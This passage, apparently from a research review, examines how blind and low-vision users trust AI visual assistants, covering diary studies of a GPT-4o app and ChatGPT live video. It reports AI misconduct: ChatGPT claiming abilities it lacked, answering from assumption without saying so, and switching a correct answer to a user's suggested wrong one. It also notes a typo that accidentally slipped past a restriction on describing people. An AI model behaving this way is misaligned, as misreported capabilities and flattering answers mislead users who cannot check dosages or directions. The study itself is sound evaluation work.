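The two readings can both be partly true, because a person can be resourceful and still miss many errors. They differ more over general warnings. Most of these participants already say they wouldn't rely on AI alone for medical or financial decisions, so a reminder that it can be wrong would add little. On either reading, marking the doubtful claim in an answer would be more useful. Chen and colleagues built a system that does this by comparing models, which some users already do by hand.

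The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether apps should state their confidence. One wanted a percentage for a scanned document, to know when to look for a human reader. Another wanted the app to mark where in the text it was unsure. A third objected that an app can only check its reading against that same reading. That is true of a single photo, but developers can measure an app's calibration on photos with known answers. A fourth thought the app was either working or not, and did not want the extra information.

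Participants agreed more about help with taking the photo. Seeing AI announces which edges of a page are in view, but the user has to work out which way to move and how far. One participant contrasted this with a human Aira agent, who tells the caller to go left, go right or move closer to the screen. Another suggested that an app could recognise a bottle by its shape and the cut-off words, then tell the user to rotate it.

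## What happens in daily use

Unlike interviews, a diary study can capture errors that users missed, because researchers can later check the answers against the photos. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did this with the 20 people who used their GPT-4o app for two weeks. The app, modelled on Seeing AI, described each photo in one sentence, and users could then ask questions about it. Afterwards, they reported in a short survey how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the information.

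Participants made 551 entries between October and December 2024, mostly in their own or other people's homes. They asked 626 questions across 375 of these entries. A Paralympic athlete running on a treadmill checked that her guide dog was still nearby. A man who was moving house asked where a particular box was. Others asked about medicines, dosages and allergens.

The ratings were high. Satisfaction averaged 4.13 out of 5 and trust 3.76, where 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 meant "trustworthy". The researchers then marked the app's responses to the 549 questions that they judged the photo could answer:

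| Response | All answerable questions | Questions about text and graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or partly correct | 346 (63%) | 64 (41%) |
| Wrong or partly wrong | 122 (22%) | 54 (35%) |
| Declined to answer | 59 (11%) | 28 (18%) |
| Ignored the question or failed | 22 (4%) | 10 (6%) |

The app answered 468 of the questions, and 26% of those answers contained something false. Among answers about text and graphics, the figure was 46% (54 of 118).

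These rates leave out the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photo, for instance because it was too blurred. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues do not report how the app handled them. The share of the app's answers that were false or had no basis in the photo could therefore range from 26%, if it declined all 77, to about 37%, if it answered them all.

### Good descriptions, worse answers

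The one-sentence descriptions were much more accurate. The researchers gave a description 3 points if it contained no fabricated details, 2 if it contained one and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.91, and 92% of descriptions scored 3.

Part of the gap comes from the difference between describing an image and answering a question about it. A model describing an image in one sentence can mention whatever is easiest to see, and leaving something out did not lower its score. To answer a question, the model must report the detail the user needs, such as the cooking time in small print. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest other causes, including training that rewards replies people like and a tendency to become less reliable as conversations get longer, but they tested neither. Conversation length probably explains little, since the average conversation had fewer than two questions.

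The difference in accuracy between the app's descriptions and its answers about text could easily mislead a user. People usually know roughly what they have pointed the phone at, so they can check the first description more easily than later answers. If it is right time after time, they may conclude that the app is reliable and then trust it about a dosage, which they cannot check. The man with the medicine bottle needed to be 90% sure. The app seems to meet his standard because it describes 92% of photos without a false detail, but only 54% of its answers about text were free of false information.

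A good description may make people more likely to trust a later answer, but the study did not test this. A test would give people the same wrong answer after an accurate description and after an inaccurate one. Consistent with the idea, one participant gradually stopped cross-checking the app's responses because they had repeatedly been accurate. That was reasonable if the responses she stopped checking were of the same kind as those she had checked.

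Many of the errors in text were small, such as a wrong address or a dose of 200mg instead of 100mg. The app's refusals were a poor sign of whether it could read a photo, and they were also inconsistent. It transcribed a letter containing one man's salary details but refused to read similar details for another participant. A third participant accidentally got past the restriction on describing people by mistyping a request as "Discord a man there".

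### Did trust follow correctness?

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues do not report whether people gave lower trust ratings to entries with wrong answers, but their totals suggest that people rated many of these entries as at least somewhat trustworthy. Participants rated 446 entries and gave only 26 of them a trust rating of 1 or 2. If wrong answers were spread evenly between rated and unrated entries, about 100 were in rated entries. For all of them to be in the 26 low-rated entries, each entry would need almost four wrong answers, more than twice the number of questions in an average conversation. However, each rating covered a whole entry, so some people may have trusted the description and doubted the answer.

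The errors that participants noticed tended to have quick consequences. One man got the wrong seat number on a plane, which caused confusion during boarding, and he gave the entry the lowest satisfaction rating. A woman gave a low trust rating after the app told her the wrong position for a button on a car stereo. In the case of the mouldy cheese, a friend who was present saw the mould. An error with delayed consequences, such as a slightly wrong address on a letter, may go unnoticed for weeks.

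Participants were more often dissatisfied or distrustful when they wanted something read than when they had other goals, and the app's answers were also least reliable for reading. But the researchers attribute the difference to refusals and to the app sometimes summarising a label instead of reading it out, so participants' wariness may have had little to do with the errors.

The same group's earlier diary study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), did test whether people trust accurate descriptions more. Sixteen people used an app with an older Microsoft captioning model, which described photos but could not answer questions. The researchers scored 316 descriptions from 1 to 3 by how well they matched what a sighted person would see. Participants trusted the accurate descriptions significantly more. The reported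 statistic corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between accuracy and trust.

People had good opportunities to tell right captions from wrong ones. Of the 316 captions, 114 did not match the photo at all. Participants also took 38 photos to test the app on things they already knew, such as a kitchen sink full of dishes. One woman could judge the app's reliability because she had taken many of her photos in a neighbourhood where she had lived for six years. The correlation may be much weaker for GPT-4o, whose errors were rarer and often confined to a single number.

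Some people also trusted captions that were wrong. A woman photographed a church pew, and the caption described it as a wooden cabinet with a white device on it. She worked out that the white object was probably the sermon notes and gave the caption 3 out of 4 for trust. She was rating how useful the caption was, not whether she believed it. Another participant was given a description of a chapel that mentioned no people and concluded that the chapel was empty. She was right, but a short description leaves out most of what is in a photo, so the lack of any mention of people is only weak evidence that nobody was there.

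The two diary studies suggest a large improvement, though some of the scales differ:

| | Captioning model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 1.96 out of 3 | 2.91 out of 3 |
| Satisfaction | 2.76 out of 5 | 4.13 out of 5 |
| Trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |
| Entries trusted at least "somewhat" | 52% | 94% |

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues convert the newer trust score to 3.07 on a four-point scale. The conversion is rough because the newer scale had two options above "somewhat" and the older one had only one. The last row avoids this problem by using the label that both scales share. The accuracy scores are not equivalent either, because the older scoring could penalise a description for missing something important, while the newer scoring penalised only fabricated details. The true improvement in descriptions is therefore probably smaller than the difference in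 scores. The older study has no comparable data on answers to questions.

### Diaries as evidence

A trust rating doesn't show what someone did next. A person who rated a dosage as trustworthy may still have asked a pharmacist. The researchers told participants not to make critical decisions based only on the app, which probably made them more careful. Participants also knew that researchers would see their photos, so they may have avoided some private or risky uses.

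All 20 people in the newer study had used similar apps before. Beginners might notice fewer errors, or they might trust the app less to begin with. Each person submitted between 5 and 62 entries, so a few frequent users had a large influence on the totals. In the older study, participants may have taken some of the test photos because they felt they had to submit something every day.

The researchers asked for one-sentence descriptions to encourage questions. Commercial apps often give much longer first replies, so more of their errors may occur there, and the gap between descriptions and answers may be narrower. GPT-4o has also had several successors, which probably make fewer mistakes with text. These diaries cannot show whether users have become better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

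### When the scene keeps changing

A user can ask about a photo again or send it to someone else, but in live video the scene may have changed before the user can check an answer. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, watched eight blind and low-vision people use ChatGPT's live video mode, which OpenAI released in December 2024. The tasks included sorting bottles, finding an umbrella and locating a lift. The researchers did not report error rates, so the study is more useful for understanding how the system fails than for estimating how often it does.

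The model worked best when nothing moved. It correctly identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa, and it helped one man tilt a bar to reduce glare before it read the label.

Silence was harder to interpret. One man asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label on a spice bottle. It agreed but said nothing as he turned the bottle all the way round, so he guessed that it could not read the label. In fact, it spoke only in reply to the user. Another man suspected this and asked. ChatGPT replied that it could describe the scene as he moved the camera, but it said nothing when he tried. One woman ended up asking 18 times whether it could see the umbrella she was looking for. A user who has asked for warnings about obstacles may take the same silence to mean that the path is clear.

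The directions were mostly wrong or unclear. ChatGPT told one woman that there was a staircase behind her when there was none. It also lost track of movement and told people to turn round when they already had. Someone who ends up in the wrong place may not know whether the directions were wrong or they followed them incorrectly.

ChatGPT sometimes answered from general knowledge instead of the picture. When one participant asked about the calories in some cartons of juice, it said that juice typically had around 150 to 170 calories per serving. The cartons in the test had 35 or 100. The word "typically" suggested that the model had not read the label. ChatGPT gave no such warning when it told another woman that the lift should be behind a door. She had to ask before it explained that it had assumed this from typical building layouts.

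Asking for a reason helped her, but expressing doubt could make the answers worse. The same woman held two bottles of spray, and ChatGPT correctly said both were ruby grapefruit. When she asked if it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer. She then asked what was on the label, and it answered peppermint citrus. This neutral question was no longer a fair test because the conversation already included her suggestion. Starting a new conversation would at least have removed her suggestion.

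ChatGPT also told several participants to check a label or look for a sign themselves. The screen briefly showed a warning against using the mode for navigation or for decisions affecting health or safety, but screen readers could not read it. Researchers walked with the participants and could step in, so nobody had to depend on the directions alone. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) notes that the few other studies of such systems in real settings also found frequent failures.

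### What the apps offer a doubtful user

Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI with GPT-4V in March 2023. According to OpenAI, the number of blind and low-vision testers grew from nearly 200 to 16,000 by September, when they were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. In an early notice about its terms that covered Be My AI, Be My Eyes told people not to use its services to cross the street or to replace a white cane or guide dog.

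Be My Eyes has since added more explicit restrictions. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) say users must not rely on Be My AI to read a prescription dosage, check food for allergens or make any other decision critical to health or safety. They also may not use it as the only basis for an action that could cause harm. The company urges anyone who breaks these rules to have a person review the result first.

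These restrictions are more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, because they name tasks in which a small error in reading text can do serious harm. But people ask about dosages because they need to know them, and participants in the diary study did so despite the researchers' caution. The restrictions also don't cover errors such as a wrong seat number.

Unlike these restrictions, a request for a better photo applies to a particular answer. Be My Eyes' help page *Using Be My AI* says the app will ask for another picture if the first is out of focus or badly centred. Such a request could help users who blame their own photos for every error, a habit that *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) also describes. Users learn less when there is no request, because a model may answer confidently even when it cannot read the text.

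The help page also suggests asking whether the picture is out of focus or whether the app can see a particular item. The second question has the same weakness as "Is this the 6mg box?" One of Chang's participants noticed that when she asked ChatGPT whether there were signs, it tended to answer as if there were.

The help page does not describe any feature that states the model's confidence or compares its answer with a second model's. One participant in the diary study wanted the app to indicate when an answer was uncertain and give its best guess. Users who want a second model's answer can send the photo to another app, but they have to compare the answers themselves.

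Both Be My Eyes and Aira let users ask a sighted person for help. In Be My AI, users can call a volunteer from within the chat, and Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses* explains how to reach one through the glasses. Aira's *In Case You Missed It* explains that users of Access AI, the company's free photo chat, can ask one of Aira's human interpreters to verify a description. One user reported in AppleVis' *Access AI from AIRA Explorer* that they got either an "OK" or a corrected description in about 30 seconds. That is quick enough for checking a medicine bottle if the photo shows the label. If it doesn't, a volunteer on a video call can ask the person to turn the bottle.

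In both cases, the user must first suspect an error or decide that the stakes justify a check. Aira and Google have tested a live video assistant in which a human interpreter monitors every session and can step in without being asked, according to Aira's *Introducing Project Astra*. The interpreter could catch errors that sound plausible to the user, but users lose the privacy that leads some people to choose AI.
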